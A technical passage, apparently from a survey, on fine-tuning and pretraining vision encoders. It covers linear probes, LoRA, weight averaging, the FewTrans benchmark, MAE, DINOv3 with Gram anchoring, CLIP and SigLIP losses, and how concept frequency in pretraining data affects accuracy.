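As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed the same two-step routine that the plant-identification entry used, with a linear probe as the first step. In the small example, the head would already be 2 after that step, so the error would be zero and the encoder would not move. Across their datasets, the routine averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, ahead of both alternatives. It also moved the embeddings in the animal dataset about 17 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

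Later work has weakened the case for training the head before full fine-tuning. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task that needs one feature missing from the pretrained encoder. When the head is trained alone, it makes up for the missing feature by giving the existing ones the wrong weights. Once full fine-tuning begins, the head has to correct those weights, and the encoder shifts as it does. In the paper's simulation, training the head first only delayed the encoder's distortion, which ended up about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning.

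Training the head much faster than the encoder throughout avoided almost all of it, though it took more epochs. In the limit where the head adjusts instantly, Boursier and Flammarion proved that the network can learn the new feature while keeping the old ones. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many features the encoder already has. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, unrelated features and a nearly ideal pretrained network. The evidence on real images is mixed. Kumar and colleagues had tried a faster head on their animal dataset, but training the head first worked better.

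Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared many fine-tuning methods on a CLIP encoder. On DomainNet, which has pictures of the same objects in several styles, they trained on one style and tested on the others. On iWildCam, which has photographs from wildlife cameras, they tested on cameras at new locations. The table gives accuracy for DomainNet and macro F1 for iWildCam, both on the shifted test data.

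| Method | DomainNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no training | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| Linear probe | 62.4 | 24.7 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 35.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 60.0 | 31.8 |
| Average of five fine-tuned models | 65.0 | 37.6 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 |

On DomainNet, full fine-tuning scored 8.6 points lower than no training at all, which confirms that it can damage a good encoder. Training the head first didn't help on either dataset. On iWildCam, where CLIP started out poor, full fine-tuning easily beat the probe, as the 2022 theory suggests for weak features. LoRA did nearly as well as full fine-tuning on iWildCam and lost only 1.1 points on DomainNet. GMixout, the paper's own method, trains a random tenth of the weights, changes which tenth during training, and holds the rest at a running average of their earlier values.

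### Averaging the old and new weights

Another way to limit the damage is to fine-tune the whole model and then move it part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged each weight with its pretrained value:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, θ₁ the fine-tuned one, and α a number between 0 and 1. Such blends usually perform well, like those that Neyshabur and colleagues made from pairs of fine-tuned models. The result is a single model that costs no more to run.

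Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions of the dataset, including sketches and artworks. The pretrained model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on the shifted sets. Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered the shifted average to 68.6%. The equal blend of the two models' weights (α = 0.5) scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, better than either model on both measures.

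This fine-tuning started from CLIP's text-based classifier, so the head was already good. The model still lost 4.8 points on shifted data, which means a randomly initialized head can't be the only cause of such losses.

Averaging also reduces the risk of choosing a bad learning rate. Two rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on shifted data differed by up to 8 points. The leaf group could easily choose the worse rate if it validated only on its own photographs. Averaging recovered most of the accuracy lost by using an aggressive rate.

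The method needs a pretrained model that already has a usable head for the task, such as the one CLIP builds from class names. On iWildCam, where the pretrained model scored below 30%, an equal average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights still scored 6.2 points higher than fine-tuning alone under distribution shift.

Newer studies have confirmed and extended the basic result. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned a CLIP-style model on 200 bird species. Averaging the tuned weights equally with the original weights raised the model's score on a held-out bird collection from 71.6% to 82.3%, and its score on the 200 species from 91.1% to 91.5%. At least some of the ability lost in tuning was therefore recoverable from the weights.

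With LoRA, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights is even simpler, because it only requires scaling the correction by α, which gives W + αBA. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) compared this method, in a video search model, with adding a "keep" term to the training loss that penalises any decline in general search ability. The keep term gave the same result as averaging in one training run, with no need to choose α.

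Plain averaging is no longer the best method. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reweights the parts of a single fine-tuned model's update before averaging, which improves the results. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a method that matches the leading alternatives while tuning only the image encoder.

### FewTrans, a benchmark for few labels

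Luo and colleagues built the FewTrans benchmark to compare pretrained models and adaptation methods when each class has at most ten training images. Its ten datasets cover sketches, textures, everyday objects, flowers, human actions, satellite images, doodles, fungi, plant diseases and aircraft. The benchmark excludes datasets that are too easy for modern models or contain many wrong labels.

For most datasets, each FewTrans task draws between 2 and 15 classes, with uneven numbers of images per class. A single task is an unreliable measure because the score depends heavily on which training images are chosen. With one image per class, the same encoder could score below 50% or above 80% on satellite images. FewTrans therefore averages scores across 600 tasks per dataset, or 6,000 in total.

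Earlier comparisons often tuned learning rates on large validation sets. A developer with ten images per class has no such set, and the best settings vary from task to task. In their benchmark, Luo and colleagues instead find reasonable settings on a separate dataset, train one model at each point on a grid around them, and average the models' scores for each test image. In one trial on satellite images, nine settings gave accuracies from 42% to 71%, and averaging the models' scores gave about 70%.

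Averaging models trained with different settings is fairer than picking the best setting with labels a developer wouldn't have, and it penalises methods that fail when the settings are slightly off. But averaging can also raise accuracy. On aircraft, the averaged models scored 63.4%, while the best single setting reached 61.9%. FewTrans scores may therefore be higher than a developer would get from training one model.

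The first comparison fully fine-tuned each pretrained model.

| Pretrained model | Pretraining images | Average accuracy | Plant diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 68.9% | 72.5% |
| Five newer ImageNet models | 1.28 million | 77.4–78.0% | 84.2–86.3% |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| CLIP-base | 400 million | 82.7% | 77.2% |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8% | 89.8% |
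| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3% | 91.8% |

The five newer ImageNet models differ in design and training method, yet their averages fall within 0.6 points of each other. Luo and colleagues conclude that the size of the pretraining set matters most. The table supports this only loosely, because the larger sets also differ in content and the models learned from them in different ways. DINOv2, a family of Meta encoders trained without labels, beat CLIP with about a third as many images.

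For the leaf group, the last column matters more than the average. CLIP did worse on plant diseases than every model except ResNet-50, and it also did badly on fungi. Species names such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus* are rare in web captions, so CLIP's text encoder gives a poor starting point for classifying those species.

The second comparison kept CLIP's image encoder and changed the adaptation method.

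| Method | What it trains | Average accuracy | Plant diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Head only | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 81.0% | 83.7% |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| BitFit | Only the constants added in each layer | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| SSF | A scale and shift for each feature | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| Adapter | Small inserted layers | 81.4% | 83.2% |
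| AdaptFormer | Another form of adapter | 81.7% | 83.6% |
| VPT | Extra input tokens | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| TSA | Task-specific adapters | 82.3% | 86.2% |

Apart from the probe, which did poorly, all the methods fall within 1.3 points of each other, with a margin of error of about one point each. Choosing a better encoder would improve results far more than choosing a better method. Kumar and colleagues summarise the earlier Kornblith experiments as finding that probes could win with very few examples, and that fine-tuning won on every dataset with more than about 30 images per class. But here fine-tuning was ahead on average even with ten or fewer.

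Luo and colleagues write that full fine-tuning consistently beats the efficient methods, but their results for image encoders show the opposite by a small margin. In a separate comparison on matched tasks, LoRA led by 0.85 points overall, with no significant difference on six of the ten datasets. Luo and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's resistance to overfitting to how little it changes the weights. That may be true, but LoRA changed them at least five times as much and did slightly better. LoRA also cut peak memory from 12.1 GB to 7.1 GB and total time from 13.3 hours to 5.5, so it looks like the better default for a group with one graphics card.

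A third comparison used both of CLIP's encoders and classified images by class name. Zero-shot CLIP scored 69.1%, and methods that mainly learn better prompts scored 80.1% to 81.5%. Fine-tuning both encoders raised the score to 82.7%, and fine-tuning only the text encoder raised it to 83.8%. On classes left out of training, the prompt methods scored below zero-shot CLIP's 69.3%, but fine-tuning both encoders reached 71.3%.

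Fine-tuning on a few images thus didn't destroy CLIP's ability to recognise other classes. But those classes came from the same datasets, so the images were similar in style. FewTrans doesn't test the larger shifts that revealed the damage on DomainNet.

### What the task loss leaves alone

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss only on the task's own training examples. Suppose the leaf group's pretrained encoder responds strongly to blue stickers, and none of its 1,600 training photographs contains one. The loss can be exactly the same whether or not the model keeps this response. Training might still weaken the response by accident, because the same weights also process leaves. LoRA and weight averaging keep the model closer to its pretrained state, which helps protect useful features but may also protect unwanted ones. Biases and backdoors can therefore survive fine-tuning, because nothing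 in the loss removes pretrained behaviour that the task data never trigger.

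## Pretraining on unlabelled images and on captioned images

ImageNet's builders paid people to check 14 million images. Nobody has done this for the billions of images in newer pretraining sets. Self-supervised learning instead computes a training signal from the images themselves, and contrastive image-text training uses the captions that web pages already attach to pictures. The choice of method affects which images a developer can use and what the encoder learns from them.

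### Filling in missing patches

Masked reconstruction hides most of an image and trains a network to predict the hidden pixels. The standard version, from 2021, is the masked autoencoder (MAE). Of the 196 patches in a 224 by 224 image, MAE hides a random 75%, or 147. The encoder processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then takes the encoder's output, adds a placeholder for each hidden patch and predicts the missing colour values. The loss is the mean squared error

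L = (1 / 768|M|) Σ ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²,

where the sum runs over the set M of hidden patches, x_i holds a patch's 768 colour values and x̂_i is the prediction. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) applies the same objective to handwriting. Visible patches add nothing to the loss. After pretraining, the developer throws the decoder away and keeps the encoder.

The high masking rate matters because neighbouring patches look alike. If only a few were missing, the network could fill them in by copying the colours next to them. Even at 75%, many hidden patches have a visible neighbour. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore hides blocks of 4 by 4 patches when training its model, Pixio. Blocks of 8 by 8 were too large, because the rest of the image doesn't determine what belongs there.

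Pixio also has a much deeper decoder. In a 32-layer MAE encoder, Yang and colleagues found that the best features for other tasks came from around layer 20 rather than the last layer. They suspect that the decoder was too weak to produce pixels on its own, so the encoder's last layers were doing part of that work. A decoder that is too strong causes the opposite problem, because it can do work that the encoder would otherwise have to do.

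### Matching a teacher

Predicting exact pixels spends effort on details such as the grain of a wall. Meta's DINO encoders predict another network's output instead. Training uses two copies of the same architecture, called the student and the teacher. The optimiser changes only the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, write the update as

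θ_teacher ← λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_student.

With λ = 0.994, the teacher moves only 0.6% of the way towards the student at each step, so the student has a stable target.

DINOv3 takes ten crops from each image, two large and eight small. A head on each network turns the embedding of a crop into scores for about 256,000 prototypes, which are learned categories without names. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the image-level loss is

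L_DINO = −Σ p_k log q_k,

where p_k is the teacher's probability for prototype k on one crop and q_k is the student's on a different crop of the same image. This is the cross-entropy used for ordinary classification, with the teacher's output in place of a human label. To lower it, the student has to give a small crop showing only the edge of a leaf the same description that the teacher gives the whole plant.

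Both networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse, which two measures prevent. First, the teacher's softmax divides the scores by a smaller number, called the temperature, than the student's does, which concentrates probability on the highest scores. (Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 0.1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.05.) Second, a balancing step spreads each batch of images across the prototypes, so that they can't all be assigned to the same one.

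DINOv3 adds a patch-level loss called iBOT. The student receives an image with some patches masked, and for each masked patch it has to match the teacher's output for the same patch in the unmasked image. A third term, KoLeo, pushes the embeddings in a batch apart. The total loss for the main training stage is

L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 L_KoLeo.

None of this requires labels, but people still decide which changes to an image should leave its description the same. The DINO family typically uses crops, flips and colour distortions. DINOv2 did better on plant diseases than any other model in the FewTrans benchmark, so training an encoder to ignore shifts in colour can't make it much worse at detecting symptoms such as the yellowing of a leaf.

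### How DINOv3's patch features decayed

Siméoni and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as DINOv2's largest model. The new model has 40 layers, and each of its embeddings has 4,096 numbers. The main training run lasted a million steps, with 4,096 images per step. The learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, so the team could keep training as long as results improved.

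The accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose throughout training, but segmentation performance peaked at around 200,000 steps and then fell, ending below its early level. To look for the cause, the team picked one patch and mapped its cosine similarity to every other patch in the image. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches lay close together on the same object. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had also become similar to it.

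Over the same period, the patch embeddings became more similar to the embedding of the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues infer that the image-level loss had come to dominate the patch-level loss. A patch embedding that mostly describes the whole image is of little use for outlining a lesion.

Their repair, Gram anchoring, uses an early checkpoint of the model as a reference for how similar the patches should be to each other. Suppose an image has P patches. X_S is the matrix of the student's patch embeddings, one per row and each scaled to length one, and X_G is the same matrix for the early checkpoint. The product X_S X_Sᵀ, called the Gram matrix, then lists the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is the squared difference between the two Gram matrices, summed over all entries:

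L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

Suppose the early checkpoint gives two patches the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. If the student gives them (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), both embeddings have changed but their similarity is still 0, so the loss is 0. If it gives them (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6. That entry appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. The student can keep improving its embeddings as long as distinct patches stay distinct.

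The team switched this loss on only after the million steps, and performance on dense tasks (those that need a prediction for each part of the image) improved within 10,000 more steps. It improved further when the team ran the early checkpoint on images at twice the resolution and shrank its feature map to fit, which smooths out noise.

| Reference for the Gram loss | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | NYUv2 depth error |
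|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Checkpoint at 200,000 steps | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Same checkpoint, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

NYUv2 is a set of indoor scenes in which the model predicts the distance to each pixel. The error is measured in metres, and lower is better. Using the checkpoint from step one million as the reference hurt performance, because its patch similarities had already decayed. Together with the gains from the earlier checkpoints, this is good evidence that the loss of similarity structure caused the decline.

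After briefly training the model on larger images, Siméoni and colleagues used it as a fixed teacher for smaller models, a process called distillation. The smaller models range from 21 million to 840 million weights, and the largest performs about as well as its teacher. Patch features did not decay during distillation, so the smaller models didn't need the Gram loss.

Because the method needs only images, it also works where captions hardly exist. With almost the same settings, the team trained a second 6.7-billion-weight model on 493 million satellite images. This model was better at physical measurement, with an average error of 2.02 metres in estimating the height of French forests, compared with 2.17 for the model trained on web images. The web model was slightly better at recognising what was on the ground, averaging 81.6% against 81.1% for classification and 75.9 against 75.0 for segmentation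 on a benchmark of land-use tasks.

### Learning from captions

CLIP's loss works on a batch of n images and their n captions. The image encoder and the text encoder each produce n embeddings, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. For each image, a softmax over all n captions gives the usual cross-entropy loss, with the image's own caption as the right answer:

L_image = −(1/n) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ].

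The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. L_text is the same calculation in the other direction, comparing each caption with all n images, and the total loss is the average of the two.

Suppose a batch has two correctly captioned images, one of a rusted wheat leaf and one of a healthy potato leaf. Each image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to the other, and τ is 0.1. Dividing by τ gives scores of 3 and 1. The probability of the right caption is e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/22.8 = 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. By symmetry, both images and both captions have the same loss, so the loss for the whole batch is also 0.13.

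Swapping the captions leaves the encoders' similarities unchanged, but the pairs labelled as matches are now the ones with a similarity of 0.10. Their probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training would then move the rusted leaf's embedding towards the words for a healthy potato leaf. The loss is calculated without checking whether the captions are true, so wrong captions, accidental or planted, can change what the model learns.

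The loss for a pair also depends on the rest of the batch. A larger batch is more likely to contain close alternatives, such as wheat rust and barley rust, which are much harder to tell apart than a wheat leaf and a bicycle. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, doubled the batch from about 32,000 pairs to 64,000 and gained 0.6 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on a group of harder tests. But the number of steps stayed the same, so the total number of samples also doubled, from 12 billion to 24 billion, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger batch from that of more samples.

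Large batches also have a drawback because they are more likely to contain similar images. If a batch contains two photographs of wheat rust, the loss treats each photograph's caption as wrong for the other, even when both captions fit both images.

### A separate decision for each pair

SigLIP, a Google model from 2023, replaced the softmax with a yes-or-no classification of each image-caption combination. With z_ij equal to 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, its loss is

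L = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j log σ(z_ij (t·s_ij + b)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a score into a probability, and t and b are learned numbers. Take the same batch with t = 10 and b = −2 (values chosen for illustration). A match scores 10 × 0.30 − 2 = 1 and a mismatch scores −1. The model gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.73 of being classified correctly, so each adds 0.31, and the loss is 4 × 0.31 / 2 = 0.63. With the captions swapped, each adds 1.31 and the loss is 2.63.

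In CLIP's loss, all the terms for an image share a denominator that covers the whole batch. SigLIP's terms are independent, so a cluster of processors can compute them separately and add up the results. A batch of 32,000 pairs has about a billion combinations, of which only 32,000 are matches. A negative value of the constant b accounts for this imbalance by making "no match" the default.

A model trained with either loss can do zero-shot classification. During training, it picks out the caption that belongs to an image from those in the batch. For classification, the leaf group's ten disease sentences replace those captions. The values of τ, t and b don't change which sentence scores highest.

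### Samples seen and unique images

Reports on these models give two easily confused measures of data. Unique images is the number of different pictures in the training set. Samples seen is the number of pictures processed during training, counting repeats, and equals the batch size times the number of steps. The table's figures are rounded, and the averages and the samples seen for DINOv3, TIPSv2 and LingBot-Vision are calculated from the published numbers.

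| Model | Training signal | Unique images | Samples seen | Average uses per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 1.7 billion | 4.1 billion | 2 |
| Pixio | Images | 2 billion | 20 billion | 10 |
| LingBot-Vision | Images | 161 million | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions, then both | 10 billion | 40 billion | 4 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 5.4 billion | 86 billion | 16 |
| TIPSv2 | Both | 116 million | 0.8 billion | 7 |

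LingBot-Vision is the encoder that Fu and colleagues trained. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) and *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduce the Google DeepMind models of the same names.

DINOv3 was trained on some images far more often than others. A tenth of its training steps used only ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which works out at about 320 uses of each, while most of its web images appeared about twice. The model never received ImageNet's labels, but ImageNet is still a more familiar test for it than the average number of uses per image suggests.

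Confusing unique pairs with samples seen can also distort comparisons. Cao and colleagues write that Perception Encoder processes 47 times as many image-text pairs as TIPSv2, but that is the ratio of unique pairs (5.4 billion to 116 million). The ratio of samples seen is about 110. TIPSv2's figures also leave out data it used indirectly. PaliGemma and Gemini, two other Google models trained on much larger collections, generated many of its captions.

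Bolya and colleagues argue that contrastive training benefits from repeats, because an image is compared with different alternatives each time. In a trial on 2.3 billion pairs, accuracy on most tests was still rising almost linearly when training stopped after 24 billion samples, or about ten passes through the data. They didn't compare repeated pairs with an equal number of new ones, so the trial shows that repeats help but not how much they help relative to new pairs.

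Models trained on the same number of samples can also use different amounts of computation. One DINOv3 sample involves ten crops and two networks, while Perception Encoder processed many of its samples at only 98 by 98 pixels.

### How the encoders compare

Siméoni and colleagues tested the largest DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models with the same linear probes. Cao and colleagues ran three of these tests on TIPSv2. Both groups kept the encoders frozen.

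| Test | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | TIPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the image encoder | 6.7 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.1 billion |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| ObjectNet, unusual views of objects (accuracy) | 79.0% | 78.6% | 80.2% | – |
| iNaturalist 2021, species (accuracy) | 89.8% | 82.7% | 87.0% | – |
| ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 51.6 |
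| NYUv2 depth error (metres) | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 | 0.334 |

The two models trained mainly on captions score less than a point higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet. On a cleaner set of ImageNet labels, all three score between 90.4% and 90.5%. DINOv3 scores at least 13 points higher than the other two on segmentation, and its depth error is about a third lower than SigLIP 2's.

Differences of two or three points between separate studies mean little. For example, Cao and colleagues list Perception Encoder at 41.5 on ADE20K, but Siméoni and colleagues measured 38.9 for the same model. Such variation is far too small to explain DINOv3's lead on dense tasks.

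Size doesn't explain DINOv3's lead on ADE20K either. Among models with about 300 million weights, DINOv3 scored 54.9 on ADE20K, SigLIP 2 scored 43.6 and Perception Encoder scored 39.7. On ImageNet with the cleaner labels, the three were within 0.1 points of each other. The smaller DINOv3 learned from a teacher with 6.7 billion weights, so its training wasn't small, but anyone who downloads it gets the benefit of that training and needs only enough compute to run the smaller model.

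Newer image-only encoders have beaten DINOv3 on some dense tasks. Fu and colleagues report that LingBot-Vision, with 1.1 billion weights, has a lower error on NYUv2 (0.296) than DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion. LingBot-Vision leads DINOv3 on one of three segmentation benchmarks and trails on the other two, scoring 53.5 on ADE20K. Its training masks patches that contain object edges and has the student predict the position and direction of those edges as well as the teacher's usual output.

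A smaller experiment suggests why this works. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-weight models on ImageNet alone and measured the share of pixels with roughly correct depth. The standard DINO and iBOT losses gave 81.4%. Always masking the edge patches with the same losses gave 81.2%, so harder masking did not help by itself. Adding the edge-prediction target raised the share to 84.4% without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

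Masked reconstruction has become competitive too. Yang and colleagues compared frozen encoders on NYUv2 by training a depth decoder on top of each. The error was 0.465 for the original MAE, 0.320 for an 840-million-weight DINOv3 and 0.268 for a 630-million-weight Pixio. With a single linear layer instead, the gap between Pixio and DINOv3 was wider, at 0.366 against 0.559. But Siméoni and colleagues measured 0.352 for the same DINOv3 model with their own linear layer, so much of that gap probably comes from how the layer was set up. Pixio also did slightly worse than DINOv3 on driving scenes when Yang and colleagues trained whole depth models on computer-generated images and tested them on real ones. They attribute this to having added no large collection of street images.

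### What captions add and what they leave out

DINOv3 is trained without captions, so it can group photographs of the same disease but cannot connect the group to the word "rust". To add this connection, Siméoni and colleagues froze a 300-million-weight DINOv3, put two new layers on top of it and trained those layers and a new text encoder with a contrastive loss on captioned images. The table compares the result with other encoders of the same size. Caption retrieval is the share of COCO photographs for which the model ranks a correct caption first. In open-vocabulary segmentation, the model labels each pixel using only the names of the classes.

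| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | Caption retrieval | Open-vocabulary segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with added text encoder | 82.3% | 63.7% | 24.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1% | 71.4% | 10.8 |
| Perception Encoder | 83.5% | 75.9% | 17.6 |
| TIPSv2 | 79.7% | 73.5% | 25.1 |

Adding text late brought DINOv3 within about a point of the caption-trained models at naming an image's main object. It did much worse at matching images to whole sentences, which often describe how several things relate. It was far better than SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder at attaching names to the right pixels, presumably because its patch features were already well separated.

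The original CLIP scored 68.3% zero-shot on ImageNet with a ViT-Base encoder, and SigLIP 2 scores 78.2% at the same size and resolution. The largest SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder models reach 85.0% and 85.4%. Captions also help models read printed text in images, since they often repeat words in the picture. *RADIO1D* (2026) notes that DINOv3 is weak at reading text and that developers of vision-language models commonly choose SigLIP 2.

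Contrastive training does little to make a model retain visual details that captions leave out. Cao and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a panda asleep on a branch. Its web caption was only a few keywords about a young giant panda in China. PaliGemma's caption added the branch and the tree, but neither caption included the panda's dangling legs. Yang and colleagues point out that subtle lighting and complicated spatial arrangements are hard to put into words.

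The loss of detail is clearest in searches for the same individual object. Siméoni and colleagues used each encoder to match a photograph of an artwork to other pictures of that work in a museum's collection. DINOv3 scored 55.4, SigLIP 2 13.9 and Perception Encoder 10.6. Hundreds of vases may share the caption "Greek vase", and an encoder can learn to match them all to that caption without learning to tell them apart.

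Cao and colleagues had Gemini write detailed image descriptions, but training on those alone worked less well than training on short captions. They reason that a long caption contains so many clues that the model can pick it out of the batch without learning much. Switching at random between long and short captions worked better, and on one benchmark it raised the rate at which the model found the right photograph for a caption from 81.7% to 85.4%.

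A model that scores poorly on dense tasks may still capture spatial detail in its earlier layers. Bolya and colleagues found that the middle layers of Perception Encoder had features that rivalled DINOv2's on spatial tasks, but the final layers discarded much of this detail in favour of a summary of the image. The same had happened in MAE, whose last layers specialised in producing pixels.

Bolya and colleagues then trained a version whose output had to match its own middle layers. Its ADE20K score rose from 38.9 to 49.3 and its depth error fell from 0.590 to 0.362. Part of that gain came from also training it to learn from SAM 2, a segmentation model trained on outlines of objects. A developer who needs spatial detail from a caption-trained encoder should still try its middle layers before replacing it.

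### Combining the two signals

Hybrid recipes train on both captions and the images themselves. SigLIP 2 starts with the sigmoid loss and a decoder that writes captions and locates what they describe. For the last 20% of training, it adds teacher-student losses like DINOv3's, on crops and on masked patches. Tschannen and colleagues report better localisation and dense features than in the original SigLIP, though SigLIP 2's scores above are still well below DINOv3's.

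TIPSv2 applies the contrastive, DINO and patch-level losses together from the start. It also changes the patch-level loss. Ordinary iBOT computes this loss only on masked patches, so the student can give the visible ones almost any embedding that helps it predict the masked ones. Cao and colleagues' version, iBOT++, makes the student match the teacher on visible patches too.

To test the effect separately, they trained a 300-million-weight CLIP model on their 116 million images with each version of the loss. The last column gives open-vocabulary segmentation scores on the Pascal Context benchmark.

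| Loss | ADE20K (mIoU) | NYUv2 depth error | Caption retrieval | Open-vocabulary segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.7 | 0.571 | 52.2% | 4.3 |
| CLIP + iBOT | 41.3 | 0.458 | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| CLIP + iBOT++ | 42.8 | 0.434 | 58.1% | 22.9 |

This is better evidence for hybrid training than a comparison of finished models, because every row uses the same images and architecture. The added losses improved the dense tasks without worsening the match between images and captions. In a larger model, ordinary iBOT slightly reduced open-vocabulary segmentation, from 18.2 to 16.4, while iBOT++ raised it to 28.2. iBOT++ still needs masking. With no masked patches, a similar model scored 1.0 on open-vocabulary segmentation of ADE20K, against 13.6 with 75% masked.

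TIPSv2 has the lowest ImageNet scores of the four main encoders, both with a linear probe and zero-shot. Cao and colleagues attribute this to their aim of doing well across many tasks. Its training set is also a small fraction of the size of the others', which may also contribute, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many uncommon animals and objects.

A developer can also combine two finished encoders without retraining either. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) joins the embedding from a caption-trained encoder to the embedding from an image-only one and trains a linear classifier on the result. For each class, the classifier's starting weights are the text embedding of the class name, followed by zeros for the image-only part, so with no labelled photographs it works like zero-shot classification. As it trains on more labelled photographs, it gives more weight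 to whichever embedding separates the classes better. The leaf group could start from the disease names and shift towards DINOv3's features as it labels more leaves.

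## Selecting pretraining data: coverage, frequency and filtering

When developers credit "more data" for a better encoder, they may mean any of five properties of the dataset. Size is the number of images. Coverage is the range of subjects that appear, so a set with no images of rusted leaves doesn't cover leaf rust. Balance is how evenly the images are spread over those subjects. Quality is whether each example is usable, such as a clear picture with an accurate caption. Match is how closely the set resembles the data in the later task. One chest X-ray model performed better after pretraining on 100,000 chest X-rays than on 1.28 million everyday photographs.

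Improving one property of a pretraining dataset can worsen another. Adding ten million selfies makes the dataset larger but less balanced, and doesn't improve its coverage of plants. Deleting blurred pictures raises quality but reduces coverage if the only photographs of a rare fungus are blurred.

### How often a concept appears

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often that concept appears in its pretraining data. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appeared in five collections of captioned images. The concepts included class names such as "goldfish", actions such as "brushing teeth" and nouns from captions. Four of the collections, CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M, have names that give their approximate size in millions of image-caption pairs. The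 fifth, LAION-Aesthetics, is a training set for image generators.

An image-caption pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. For the captions, software reduced each noun to its dictionary form, so that "leaves" became "leaf", and built an index from every word to the captions containing it. For a concept of several words, the team kept the captions that contained all of them. For the images, the tagging model RAM++ estimated the probability that each concept was present, using a short description of the concept written by GPT-4. The team accepted tags with a probability of at least 0.7.

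They tested ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets and on two datasets that require matching images to captions. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f),

where f is the number of matching pairs and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. The table gives zero-shot classification accuracy for four CLIP models with the same ViT-Base image encoder. The last column is an average calculated from the four columns before it.

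| Pretraining set | f = 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.1 |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.2 |

Suppose a pretraining set contains 500 captioned photographs of a leaf disease, CLIP identifies the disease 60% of the time, and b is 6. (The value of b is close to that for LAION-400M; the other figures are invented.) Reaching 66% would take 5,000 photographs, 72% would take 50,000 and 78% would take 500,000. The first six-point gain requires 4,500 new photographs and the third requires 450,000. This is the "exponential data" in the paper's title. The leaf group could instead fine-tune on its own labelled photographs, which would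 require far fewer photographs.

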